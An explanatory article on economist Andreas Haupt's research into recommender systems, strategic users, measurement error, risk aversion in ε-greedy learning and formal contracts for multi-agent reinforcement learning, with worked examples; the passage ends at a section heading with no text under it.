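# Andreas Haupt on recommender systems, AI audits and consumer protection

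## Haupt's career and the question behind his research

Andreas Haupt is an economist and computer scientist who studies how software estimates what people want and how to tell whether the results serve them. Much of his work concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show a person, usually based on that person's past behaviour. He has also written about auctions that collect as little private information as possible, software agents that learn alongside one another, and ways for outsiders to test AI systems. Nearly all of his research is joint work. It draws on economic theory, statistics and reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards.

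### Education and posts

Haupt's *Curriculum Vitæ* lists three degrees from the University of Bonn: a bachelor's in mathematics (2014), a master's in mathematics (2017) and a master's in economics (2018). He added a bachelor's in computer science from Goethe University Frankfurt in 2019. Between 2017 and 2019 he taught mathematics and computer science at a German school as a fellow of Teach First Deutschland. *learn, teach, decide*, a blog from his early years as a doctoral student, still offers lesson plans from that time.

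He began a PhD in Engineering-Economic Systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019 and interrupted it twice to work for competition authorities. In spring 2021 he was a trainee at the European Commission's Directorate-General for Competition in Brussels, in the unit for data markets and e-commerce. In summer 2023 he was a fellow at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer protection law.

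In *Andreas Alexander Haupt*, a Stanford HAI profile he wrote near the end of his doctorate, Haupt lists four supervisors: Alessandro Bonatti of MIT's business school, Harvard economist Eric Maskin, and computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and David Parkes of Harvard. MIT awarded him the degree in February 2025. In his thesis, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (2025), Haupt studied the design of personalization algorithms and the economic consequences of using them.

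Haupt then held a postdoctoral fellowship in human-centered AI at Stanford, with a joint appointment in economics and computer science, according to Foresight Institute's *Andreas Haupt*. His advisers were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo. By November 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab described him as an AI Institute Fellow-in-Residence at the research funder Schmidt Sciences, a Digital Fellow at the lab, and a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. The Harvard programme's own page, Carr-Ryan Center's *Technology and Human Rights*, confirms the Harvard fellowship for 2026–27. Stanford Impact Labs' *Andreas Haupt* records that he also holds a 2026 fellowship there to audit chatbot recommendations with a German consumer organisation.

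### A video that someone regrets

In the profile from his last year at MIT, Haupt says he studies how large-scale estimation affects the design of economic institutions that try to learn what participants want. An ordinary evening with a phone gives a concrete example.

Suppose a woman opens a video app at eleven at night to watch one cooking clip. The app starts a clip of a street argument. She watches it to the end, then two more like it, and the next morning she wishes she had gone to bed. The app records three completed views but not her regret. If the recommender treats a completed view as a sign of liking, it will raise its estimate of how much she likes street arguments and show her more of them the next night. She will probably watch some because the app puts them in front of her, and those views will seem to confirm that estimate.

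The system records behaviour, infers a preference from it, and acts on the inference in a way that alters the next round of behaviour. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, describe this as a feedback loop, and some of the TikTok users they surveyed had noticed it. One respondent nearly always got drawn into certain clips and thought this was why the app kept offering them, although they served mostly as "background noise".

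The mistake in the example is confusing engagement with user welfare, which means how well off a person is by their own considered standards. Clicks or viewing time may not reflect that welfare. The woman spent more time watching, but over breakfast she judges herself worse off.

### Inference with honest intentions

In his models of recommendation, Haupt mostly sets aside the company's profit motive as an explanation, though the company presumably earns money from her attention. He assumes that the platform's goals exactly match its users' and studies what can still go wrong.

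Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, writes the signal that a recommender receives about a person as

σ(θ) = θ + ε(θ)

Here θ stands for what the person likes and ε for measurement error. The recommender observes only their sum. To estimate θ well, it has to combine that sum with the information it already has about users in general, which statisticians call a prior.

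The paper then works with two groups of users. A minority, making up a share α of the population, likes one kind of content, and the majority likes another. The recommender scores 1 when it serves a person the content they like and 0 otherwise. In one version the signals from minority users scatter around 0 and those from majority users around 1, both in a bell curve with standard deviation κ. The best rule is to serve minority content only when the signal falls below a cut-off:

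x* = ½ + κ² ln(α / (1 − α))

If the two groups were the same size, the logarithm would be zero and the cut-off would be halfway between them. Because the minority is smaller, the logarithm is negative and the cut-off moves towards the minority's end of the scale. It moves further as the noise grows.

If the minority is 10% of users and κ is 0.5, the cut-off is about −0.05, so a user with a signal of 0, the most typical signal for the minority, gets majority content. Only about 46% of minority users get what they like, compared with about 98% of majority users. Minority content makes up about 6% of recommendations, although 10% of people want it. Nobody at this imaginary company wants to harm the minority, and the rule does maximise the number of satisfied users. If the signal were pure noise, the recommender would satisfy the most users by showing everyone majority content.

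The assumption that a platform is benevolent is generous, and it limits what such a model can show about any actual company. But it helps separate two complaints that people often confuse, that a platform has the wrong goals and that it has misjudged what its users want. Changing a company's motives would address the first complaint but not the second.

The bell-curve errors in this model are random, so more observations of the same person would tend to average them out. But in the late-night video example, the woman's errors all point the same way, so more nights of data would reinforce the recommender's wrong conclusion.

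Haupt takes up errors of that second sort in *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a Stanford textbook he wrote with Sang Truong and Koyejo. The book grew out of notes for a graduate course, and its chapter on combining preferences, *Aggregation*, has a section on what the three call the inversion problem. Economists have traditionally relied on revealed preference, the assumption that someone who chooses one thing over another prefers it. The section lists ways this assumption can fail. Habits outlast the tastes that formed them, people choose badly when tired or distracted, and the same taste can lead to different choices in different settings. People may also choose strategically, based on what the choice will bring them later.

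Their example is a smart pantry that records a person taking Doritos whenever they are available. Its software infers that the person prefers Doritos and stocks more, but the person may want to eat better and give in only because the bag is there. They also mention doctors, whose prescribing changes as they tire over the working day. Software trained on all those decisions equally would learn the effects of fatigue as well as medical judgment.

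One response is to ask people. In a short chapter of the thesis, Haupt proposes stated regret about past consumption as a new type of data and presents a tool for collecting it. For the woman with the street arguments, this would supply the fact missing from her viewing record. It would not measure her welfare directly, though, because what people say they regret may depend on when someone asks them and on what they think they ought to regret. A recommender that used such answers would have a second noisy signal in addition to the viewing record.

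### What economics adds to the alignment problem

This difficulty is closely related to what computer scientists call the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that pursue what people want. One established approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which software observes a person's actions and infers the goals that would explain them. The classical form assumes that the person simply acts on their preferences. Hadfield-Menell and others later developed a cooperative version in which the person knows that the machine is learning and acts partly to teach it.

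Haupt and colleagues place their own model of recommendation in this second tradition, but they extend the usual setting of one person and one machine to a large population of users with different tastes. Economists have long studied the consequences of this change, chiefly incentives and disagreement.

Incentives come first because they affect what behaviour means. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. The standard example is an auction. Suppose four people bid 2, 6, 4 and 1 for a painting. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, here 4. If the painting is worth 6 to the winner, they could not have done better than to bid 6. A bid of 5 would have won the painting at the same price, and a bid of 3 would have lost it. The others would not gain by exaggerating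 either. The person who values the painting at 4 could win by bidding 7, but would then pay 6.

If the winner instead pays their own bid, bidders gain nothing by bidding their full value, so everyone bids lower, by an amount that depends on how they expect the others to bid. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only their own. In this auction's equilibrium, everyone bids less than their value.

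The same people bid on the same painting in both auctions, but an observer who reads bids as values would be right only in the first. Viewing data has the same weakness, because the meaning of a click depends on the rule that turns clicks into recommendations and on whether users know about that rule and plan around it.

Haupt has also worked directly on auctions. With the economist Zoë Hitzig he introduced contextual privacy, the requirement that whoever runs a mechanism should learn only the private information needed to compute its outcome. An auction meets the requirement if the price falls until someone accepts it and that person pays it. The auctioneer learns what the winner will pay, and about everyone else only that they did not accept a higher price. According to Haupt's summary of the result, few commonly studied rules can meet the requirement when the designer has to question participants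 one at a time. The second-price auction is one of the harder cases, and Haupt and Hitzig offer a procedure for it that reveals less than the familiar auction with rising bids. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2026.

Disagreement is the other subject that economists studied first. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of different answers, and raters disagree. Suppose one ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever answer the model learns to give, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative. Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result, that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions together.

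Designers can get around such results by giving something up, and choosing what to give up is partly a moral decision. The Stanford chapter discusses Community Notes, a system in which users rate explanatory notes attached to social media posts. A simple majority vote would favour whatever the largest political camp likes. Community Notes instead fits a statistical model that separates a note's general quality from the match between its slant and the rater's. It selects notes that score well on quality alone, so a note that only one camp admires gets little credit. Some people will think this fair, while others may feel it penalises a camp that happens to be right.

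Economics does not settle the argument between them. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo write in the *Conclusion* of their Stanford book that learning from preferences does not solve the alignment problem by itself, and that designers still have to decide whose preferences to learn from, how to combine them, and when to override them.

### How the strands connect

Haupt's thesis covers several parts of the loop in which users' behaviour shapes a system's inferences and those inferences shape behaviour. In one chapter, he studies how the precision of the reward signal affects what a learning algorithm comes to favour. In others, he examines who is harmed when a recommender measures preferences badly and how much a service needs to know about its users. His work on strategic users is related, since people who understand the loop may try to steer it.

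Other papers start from the learning software and examine what attitude to risk an algorithm picks up from its training and whether contracts can help learning agents cooperate. In the work on auditing, an outsider with limited access has to infer how a system treats its users. Haupt's interest in testing AI systems together with their users, which he and his co-authors call centaur evaluations, comes from a similar concern, because a system's effect on a person depends on what that person does with it.

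## How recommender systems misread users who plan ahead

The woman in the late-night video example watched whatever held her attention without thinking about what the app would learn from it. Other people do think about it. One TikTok user, whose feed sometimes got too dark, described liking animal and comedy videos just to make it lighter. A recommender that treats those likes simply as signs of taste will overestimate how much this person enjoys animal videos.

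Haupt and colleagues study strategic users, who choose what to consume now partly to change what the system will recommend later. Their 2023 paper combines a survey, a mathematical model and three proposed remedies. The model again assumes a benevolent platform.

### What TikTok users reported

Haupt and colleagues surveyed US TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and analysed the 100 complete responses out of 118. Nearly 60% of respondents said they curate their feeds. The paper reports that 21% watch more of what they want to see again and 17% use explicit signals such as likes and follows.

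Around 30% of survey respondents said they would behave differently if TikTok offered a private mode that recorded nothing. Some would watch videos they now avoid because they don't want more of the same in their feed. The survey also asked what people would watch if they wanted to see less make-up content. Most picked American football and weightlifting, and more than half explained their choices by referring to what is traditionally for men or women. People who use stereotypes to steer their feeds in this way will appear more stereotypical in the recommender's data than they are.

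The sample was small, more than 80% white and older than TikTok's usual audience. Participants reported their own behaviour, in answer to a question that raised the idea of curating. The 60% includes those who only press "like" or "follow", which takes almost no effort. A smaller share said they watched or avoided videos against their own taste, which is the behaviour in the model.

### The platform commits, users choose, the platform recommends

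The platform first fixes a policy, a rule that turns every possible record of consumption into a recommendation. Users know this rule. The cold start follows, an early phase in which the recommender has little information about a user and shows varied content to gather more. Each user chooses a plan, which sets the probability of consuming an item of each type when it comes up. Because consumption is partly random, two people with the same plan can leave different records. The platform then applies its rule to the record and serves the user one type of content from then on.

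In the cold start, a user gains 1 from consuming an item they like, loses 1 from consuming an item they dislike, and gets 0 from skipping. On average this adds up to

Σⱼ pⱼ (2 min{θⱼ, aⱼ} − aⱼ)

The sum runs over the content types j. The platform shows type j at rate pⱼ, the user likes an item of that type with probability θⱼ, and the plan is to consume it with probability aⱼ. The expression min{θⱼ, aⱼ} is the smaller of these two probabilities.

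For a user who likes 90% of cooking clips, the bracket equals 0.9 if she watches exactly those. It falls to 0.8 if she watches every clip, because she sits through the ones she dislikes, and to 0.5 if she watches only half of all the clips. The sum is largest when aⱼ equals θⱼ for every type, so a user who cares only about the present consumes honestly.

A user who looks ahead also counts the recommendation phase, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) times the probability of liking the type of content the platform ends up serving. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the future more weight. Haupt and colleagues show that honest consumption by everyone cannot be an equilibrium if δ is high enough, the platform serves at least two types of content, and some technical conditions hold. At least one user would gain by distorting what they consume.

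How much harm this does depends on the platform. A naive platform assumes that everyone consumes honestly, so it mistakes distorted plans for real tastes. A platform that anticipates strategy works out how users will respond to each possible rule before picking one. Economists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader moves first and followers react. Such a platform could always choose the naive platform's rule, so on average it serves users at least as well. But it has to know how tastes are distributed among its users, and most of its data come from people who may already be distorting what they consume.

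### One minority user's best response

In the paper's main example, the platform shows three types of content equally often: majority-preferred, mainstream and minority-preferred. With the small number ε set here to 0.1, majority users like all majority-preferred content, 90% of mainstream content and no minority-preferred content. Minority users like 90% of mainstream content, 90% of minority-preferred content and no majority-preferred content. The future counts twice as much as the present.

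The platform serves minority content to anyone who consumed some of it or consumed neither of the other two types. Everyone else gets majority content. The table gives the results for a single minority user under this rule, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Plan | Cold start | Chance of minority content later | Value of later content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consume honestly | 0.60 | 81% | 1.45 | 2.05 |
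| Skip mainstream, otherwise honest | 0.30 | 100% | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Skip mainstream, consume all minority content | 0.27 | 100% | 1.80 | 2.07 |

The recommender system misreads an honest user if she happens to consume something mainstream and nothing from the minority category. The model treats the number of items she consumes of each type as a Poisson variable, the standard description of counts of rare events, with an average of 0.3. The chance of consuming none of a given type is therefore e^(−0.3), or about 74%, and the chance of this combination is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 19%. She can prevent it by skipping all mainstream content, although she enjoys most of it.

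Her gain is only 0.05 and depends on the set-up. If the future counted less than about 1.7 times as much as the present, she would do better to be honest. The cold start is also very short, since even a user who wanted everything would consume only one item on average. In a longer cold start, an honest minority user would nearly always reveal some of her minority tastes, and under this rule she would then have little reason to hide her other tastes.

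Both groups like mainstream content equally often, so if everyone consumed honestly, watching it would not reveal a person's group. Watching it counts against the minority user only because the platform has come to expect minority users to avoid it. That expectation also keeps the platform from recognising that she would be happy with mainstream recommendations. If the platform served mainstream content to everyone, she could consume honestly and her total would be 2.40.

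Haupt and colleagues present this rule, together with plans for both groups, as a full equilibrium, but the printed details don't support that. Their formula for the minority's size gives about 57% when ε is 0.1, which is a majority. This looks like a sign error, because a share of about 43% would produce the balance their calculation requires. The plan they state for minority users, shown in the table's last row, is worse than skipping mainstream content and otherwise being honest. Majority users, whom the paper describes as honest, would gain very slightly by watching all mainstream content. No corrected version seems to have appeared. The example shows why a minority user might hide a taste she shares with everyone else, but it gives her no reason to watch minority content she dislikes.

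The paper also contains a more general argument that distortion hurts the group that engages in it. When there are two groups of users, each user would do at least as well if the others in their group consumed honestly, because distortion makes the whole group's tastes look more extreme than they are.

### Three remedies and what they require

A platform could over-represent minorities in the data, for instance by copying their records before it trains the recommender. The cut-off formula from Haupt's measurement-error model illustrates the trade-off. In the earlier example, the minority was 10% of users and κ was 0.5. If the platform treated the minority as 25% of users, the share of minority users who get what they like would rise from 46% to 67%. That share would fall from 98% to 94% among majority users, and from 93% to 91% among all users. The platform needs a way to recognise minority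 users, and someone has to decide how large a loss to the majority is acceptable.

An automatic incognito mode would ignore some of what users consume. The platform might announce that watching widely liked content has no effect on recommendations, so that people can enjoy it freely. For this to work, users have to believe the promise, and the platform has to keep it even when the ignored data would be useful.

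It also has to decide what to serve people whose remaining record is blank. In the example, the minority user's total rises to 2.40 if such people still get minority content, but drops to about 1.08 if they get majority content. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in the cold start may come with a loss later, but argue that being able to make such promises never lowers welfare, because restricting a player's options cannot create new equilibria. In general, however, it can, because removing an option can remove the player's way out of a bad outcome.

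The platform could instead redesign the cold start around content that people are likely to enjoy and that reveals differences between them. These aims often conflict. In the example, mainstream content pleases both groups but doesn't tell honest users apart, while each of the other types tells them apart well but bores one group. To find content that does both, the platform would already need to know a fair amount about people's tastes, which it uses the cold start to learn.

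Haupt and colleagues also see promise in explicit feedback such as likes and follows, since users don't have to give up anything enjoyable to send it. They suggest that a platform could use this feedback without accounting for strategic behavior. But the person who liked animal videos to escape a dark feed was using likes strategically.

### Testing the premise

A later experiment measured what people do as well as what they report. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's taste in music. After a warm-up session, some learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some learned that it would give more weight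 to listening time, and the rest received no such information. Everyone's songs came from the same random draw, so better recommendations could not explain any difference in behaviour.

People who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard about listening time. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

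Participants may simply have done what the instructions hinted at, but Cen and colleagues point out that the promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls that no instruction mentioned. The experiment found no strong evidence that information about the algorithm had a larger effect on participants who expected recommendations. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the effect should be larger for them if people respond to such information in order to improve their recommendations. Participants might have been acting on habits from real music services or simply following the instructions.

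In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering recommendations on the platforms they normally use. The figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied widely across ten runs. The experiment is good evidence that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, at least in a music player. It did not test whether minorities distort their choices more than others, or whether anyone gets better recommendations as a result.

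Some users also try to change what other people see. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to promote books by marginalised authors. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models such campaigns. Many recommenders predict a person's ratings from those of similar people, using only the strongest patterns in a table of users' ratings of items. If a minority's tastes form a weak pattern, the recommender drops it and offers those users popular items. A group of majority users can prevent this by rating a niche item more highly than they honestly would. They have to raise their ratings enough for the recommender to keep the pattern, but not so much that it mistakes them for minority users.

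When a campaign meets these conditions, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. A platform that values engagement also benefits, because the participants interact more. This account of distortion is more hopeful than the 2023 paper's, in which each minority user acts alone and gives up content she enjoys.

Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. They also simulated a campaign to do this, using data from Goodreads, a site where readers track and rate books. Recommendations for the targeted readers improved considerably, with little loss of accuracy overall. However, the simulation enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than a real campaign would probably attract.

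### Tastes that change with exposure

These models assume that people have settled tastes, which they either reveal or disguise. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) instead models how recommendations change people's tastes. Its example is Alice, who doesn't like sports but keeps getting sports videos. Psychologists have described several effects this might have on her. Under mere exposure, she comes to like sports as they grow familiar. Under operant conditioning, her taste moves towards sports if the videos are better than she expected and away if they are worse. Under hedonic adaptation, she drifts back to her usual level of interest whatever the app shows her.

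The formula for mere exposure is

πₜ₊₁ − πₜ = γ (vₜ − πₜ)

Here πₜ represents her tastes at time t, vₜ represents the video she sees, and γ is the strength of the effect. Tastes and videos are points in the same space of features. If γ is 0.1, each video closes a tenth of the gap between her tastes and the video. Ten similar videos in a row would close about 65% of it. The TikTok user who liked animal videos as a tactic might become fond of them.

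This makes it harder to judge a recommender by the usual measures. Curmei and colleagues simulated one that shows people only content in the direction their tastes have just moved. It did worse than a standard method when tastes were fixed, but when tastes changed with exposure, it beat that method on both engagement and diversity of consumption by shifting people's tastes, as it was designed to do. A company that tracked only those two measures would think the system had improved.

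The evidence comes from simulations, and Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their formulas fit real users. Their formula for operant conditioning predicts that a person's interest will repeatedly rise and fall, but they found no record of this in the psychological literature, so the formula may be wrong.

### When errors help a minority

In his 2025 paper on measurement error, Haupt again assumes that tastes are fixed and asks how much the form of the error matters. In the bell-curve example, the minority was at a disadvantage even though the noise was the same for both groups. Haupt proves a more limited result for any symmetric error, meaning roughly one that blurs both groups in the same way. Under such an error, minority content never makes up a larger share of recommendations than the minority's share of the population.

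With asymmetric errors, minority content's share of recommendations can be anything from zero to twice the minority's share of the population. Suppose 10 of 100 users belong to the minority, and the platform's signal flags all 10 of them along with 10 majority users by mistake. A flagged user is equally likely to belong to either group, so the platform loses nothing by serving minority content to all 20. Every minority user then gets what they like, but 10 of the 90 majority users do not. Haupt takes the mathematics from Bayesian persuasion, which studies, for example, how a prosecutor can choose what to investigate so that a rational judge convicts as often as possible.

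In his thesis, Haupt connects this result to strategic users, suggesting that errors may become asymmetric because some people work to make their tastes clear. He cites the TikTok survey as evidence that people do this. If someone with unusual interests chooses carefully what to skip and like, their tastes may be easier to infer than an average viewer's. But the 2025 model takes the errors as given and measures only whether people get the content they prefer, so it leaves out the effort they put into making their tastes clear.

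### Beyond the intentions of operators and users

Haupt is also one of more than thirty co-authors of *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which looks beyond satisfying users and calls for aligning AI systems and institutions together. An earlier workshop version by Lowe, Edelman and colleagues explains that an AI system that perfectly follows intentions can still lead to dangerous outcomes if the institutions around it have the wrong aims.

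A video app could work exactly as its operator intends and still keep people up at night, if the operator earns more the longer they watch. Following users' intentions may not be enough either. Readers might all get the books they ask for while new authors find no audience, and estimating each reader's taste better would not help those authors.

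## Hidden risk preferences and binding contracts in learning agents

A new author may fail to find readers even if the recommender has a good aim and collects only honest ratings, because the rule it uses to learn from those ratings can work against books that divide opinion. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) show in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that one simple, widely used learning rule avoids options with variable rewards, although nobody designed it to. The paper was published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2024.

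### How ε-greedy comes to avoid risk

The rule, called ε-greedy, keeps an average of the rewards each action has produced so far. In most rounds it takes the action with the highest average. With a small probability ε, it picks among all the actions at random, in case one is better than its average so far. It observes a reward only for the action it takes.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0, while action B gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, so an algorithm indifferent to risk would end up choosing each half the time. Haupt and Narayanan prove that ε-greedy ends up choosing A almost always if its exploration rate decreases in the right way.

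If ε is 0.1 and the first try of B returns −1, B's average falls below A's, and the algorithm then takes B only when it explores. Half of its explorations land on A, so it tries B in 5% of rounds, or once every 20 rounds on average. If the first try had returned +1, the algorithm would take B in 95% of rounds and quickly collect more payoffs. B's lead would not last, because its payoffs average 0. Good and bad luck are equally likely, but the algorithm soon corrects an overestimate of B, while it gathers little data to correct an underestimate.

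With ε fixed at 0.1, a standard approximation for random walks gives B about a 19% chance of being ahead in any given late round. With ε fixed at 0.01, the chance falls to about 7%, so less exploration strengthens the preference for safety.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem gives conditions under which the probability that ε-greedy chooses the best action tends to 1. The best action is the one with the highest mean payoff or, if several tie, the one among them with the least spread. Its payoff must be fixed, and the payoffs of the others must vary continuously and symmetrically around their means. The value of ε must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, so that the algorithm never stops exploring. Setting ε to 1/t in round t meets both conditions. The result also holds for payoffs of +1 and −1.

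The proof tracks the running total of B's payoffs, which is positive when B is ahead. Late in the process, the total has probably gone many rounds without crossing zero. To stay positive that long, it must remain above zero despite a new random payoff in nearly every round. The chance that a symmetric random walk stays positive for n steps is about 1/√(πn), or 6% for 100 steps. A negative total hardly moves, so it can easily stay negative for 100 rounds.

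When ε is 1/t, the effects of bad luck can last a very long time. Between rounds 10 and 1,000, the algorithm explores only four or five times on average, and it picks B in about half of those tries.

Haupt and Narayanan also ran simulations outside the theorem's conditions. When all the actions with the highest mean had variable payoffs, ε-greedy still favoured the less variable ones, though not exclusively. In another simulation, the algorithm chose between a certain payoff of 0 and a risky action with a slightly higher average payoff, spread evenly between −1 and 1.2. After 1,000 rounds, it was still choosing the certain 0 more than half the time. It eventually finds the better action, but a new product could leave the market before then.

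### Two ways to correct it

One correction divides each payoff by the square root of the probability that the algorithm would choose that action. A payoff from B is then multiplied by about 4.5 if the algorithm was choosing B in 5% of rounds, and by just over 1 if it was choosing B in 95%. When B is behind, the running total moves less often but in larger steps, and the square root makes the variance per round the same as when B is ahead.

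Dividing by the probability itself would be more natural for statisticians because it gives an unbiased estimate of B's value, but in a simulation it overcorrected and made the algorithm favour the risky action. The proof for the square root covers only two actions with a mean of zero, one of them certain, and requires exploration that fades more slowly than 1/√t. When Haupt and Narayanan added a third action that was plainly worse than both, the algorithm again preferred the safe action.

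Their other correction adds a bonus to the average of each action:

ρ √(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. With ρ at 2, after 1,000 rounds, an action with 10 tries gets a bonus of about 1.66 and one with 990 tries gets about 0.17. Even if B had lost all 10 of its tries, its score would be 0.66, ahead of A's 0.17, and the algorithm would try B again. The bonus works for any number of equally good actions, provided ρ is large enough. With ρ at 0.02, the simulated algorithm was risk-averse again.

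The bonus comes from upper confidence bound methods. In an early workshop abstract, *Risk Aversion of Online Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan credited these methods with removing the bias from their estimates. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, show that plain averages of the resulting data are still biased. For actions tied for best, the bias relative to the statistical noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln T), where T is the number of rounds, so it is less than a third smaller after a million rounds than after a thousand. More exploration reduces the bias but uses more rounds on inferior actions. A platform could therefore give two equally good products the same exposure and still record misleading averages for them.

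### Content that divides its audience

If every viewer rates a cooking clip 3 out of 5, while half rate a comedy sketch 5 and the other half rate it 1, the averages are equal, but ε-greedy will learn to show the cooking clip. Haupt and Narayanan expect "noisier" content to be mostly less mainstream and more marginalised, and they expect platforms to grow more uniform as their algorithms drop it. They offer no data for either claim. Their mathematics concerns variable feedback rather than niche content as such, and some niche content gets very steady ratings from a small, loyal audience.

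The size of the audience plays no part here, unlike in Haupt's model of measurement error, where a minority lost out because it was smaller and its signals were noisy. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, apply the result to competition between sellers. If a platform can more accurately measure how well its own brand suits customers than how well a rival's does, a risk-averse algorithm will favour the platform's brand even when the two are equally good. Established sellers could gain an advantage over newcomers in the same way. Haupt and Narayanan raise a similar worry about lenders, whose algorithms might reject applicants from groups with more variable credit records even though those applicants are just as likely to repay.

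It is unclear how far this carries over to a large commercial recommender. In the model, one algorithm repeatedly faces the same choice, with no information about who is watching. A personalised system could learn which viewers enjoy the comedy sketch, and much of the apparent noise would turn out to be differences in taste. Personalisation would help less during the cold start, when the system knows little about anyone.

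### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

When several agents learn side by side, the choices that are best for each one can leave the group worse off. Computer scientists and economists call this a social dilemma. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) take a remedy from economics. Before acting, agents may voluntarily accept a contract that transfers reward between them under conditions set in advance. Once they accept, the transfers are binding. The work first circulated in 2022 as *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*.

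In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a contract makes any defector pay the other agent 3. The table shows what one agent receives.

| Agent's choice | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
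|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Without the contract, each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. The contract makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other does, so both cooperate and get 3. Any payment above 2 would have this effect. If both agents defect, their payments cancel out.

Both agents accept because each can foresee these outcomes. The contract takes effect only if both agree, so an agent that refuses gets 1 instead of 3. They never have to pay, since neither defects.

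It matters that both sides must agree to the contract. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, cites Jackson and Wilkie's result that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the total is as large as possible

Haupt and colleagues extend the idea to Markov games, in which agents act over many steps and their actions change the situation they face next. If every agent can observe everything and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal, meaning that it maximizes the agents' total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's plan remains its best choice from every point the game could reach, which rules out empty threats.

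In the simplest case, one agent proposes a contract and the other accepts or refuses it. The second agent will accept any contract that leaves it at least as well off as having none. The proposer keeps the rest of their combined payoff, so it does best by making that payoff as large as possible and setting the transfers so that the second agent gets just enough to accept.

The same logic allows very unequal results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a flat fee of 2 that the other agent pays whatever happens. Both would still cooperate, but the proposer would end up with 5 and the other agent with 1, which is what the other agent would get without a contract. The theorem concerns only the total, which is 6 with or without the fee.

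### From equilibrium to learning

Learning agents may not find the equilibrium that a theorem describes, so Haupt and colleagues tested contracts in one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource. Pollution is a typical dilemma because whoever cleans up bears the cost while everyone benefits, and a contract can make the others pay for the cleaning.

An agent that accepts a contract early in training has not yet learned how to act under it, so its first results may be poor. It may then start to refuse similar contracts before it learns their value, much as ε-greedy abandons an action after an unlucky start. To ease such exploration problems, Haupt and colleagues developed Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, a training method inspired by research on agents with several goals.

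Success in these simulations depends on conditions that are easier for a programmer to arrange than for a court or a company. The simulation records everything each agent does and can transfer reward between agents without anyone's cooperation.

### Hidden actions and long contracts

Suppose that only half of all defections in the prisoner's dilemma are detected. A payment of 3 then costs a defector 1.5 on average, so defecting against a cooperator yields 3.5 and is again better than cooperating. Preventing this would require a payment of more than 4, which the defector might not have. For agents that cannot observe everything, the journal version proves a weaker result, that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare. This result only compares sets of contracts and does not guarantee the highest possible total welfare.

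A rich set of contracts is also hard to write down. If two agents each have five actions, there are 25 joint actions, so a complete contract covering 1,000 possible situations would need 25,000 entries. With five such agents, it would need more than three million. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* raises this objection to contracts over joint actions and proposes that agents exchange shares of their rewards instead. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) looks for the smallest exchange that resolves a dilemma in games with many steps.

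In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent would have to hand over a little more than 40% of its earnings. At exactly 40%, a lone defector keeps 3 of the 5 it earns, the same as it would get by cooperating. This doesn't require anyone to observe actions or list situations, but someone still has to verify earnings and enforce the payments.

### Language models as contracting parties

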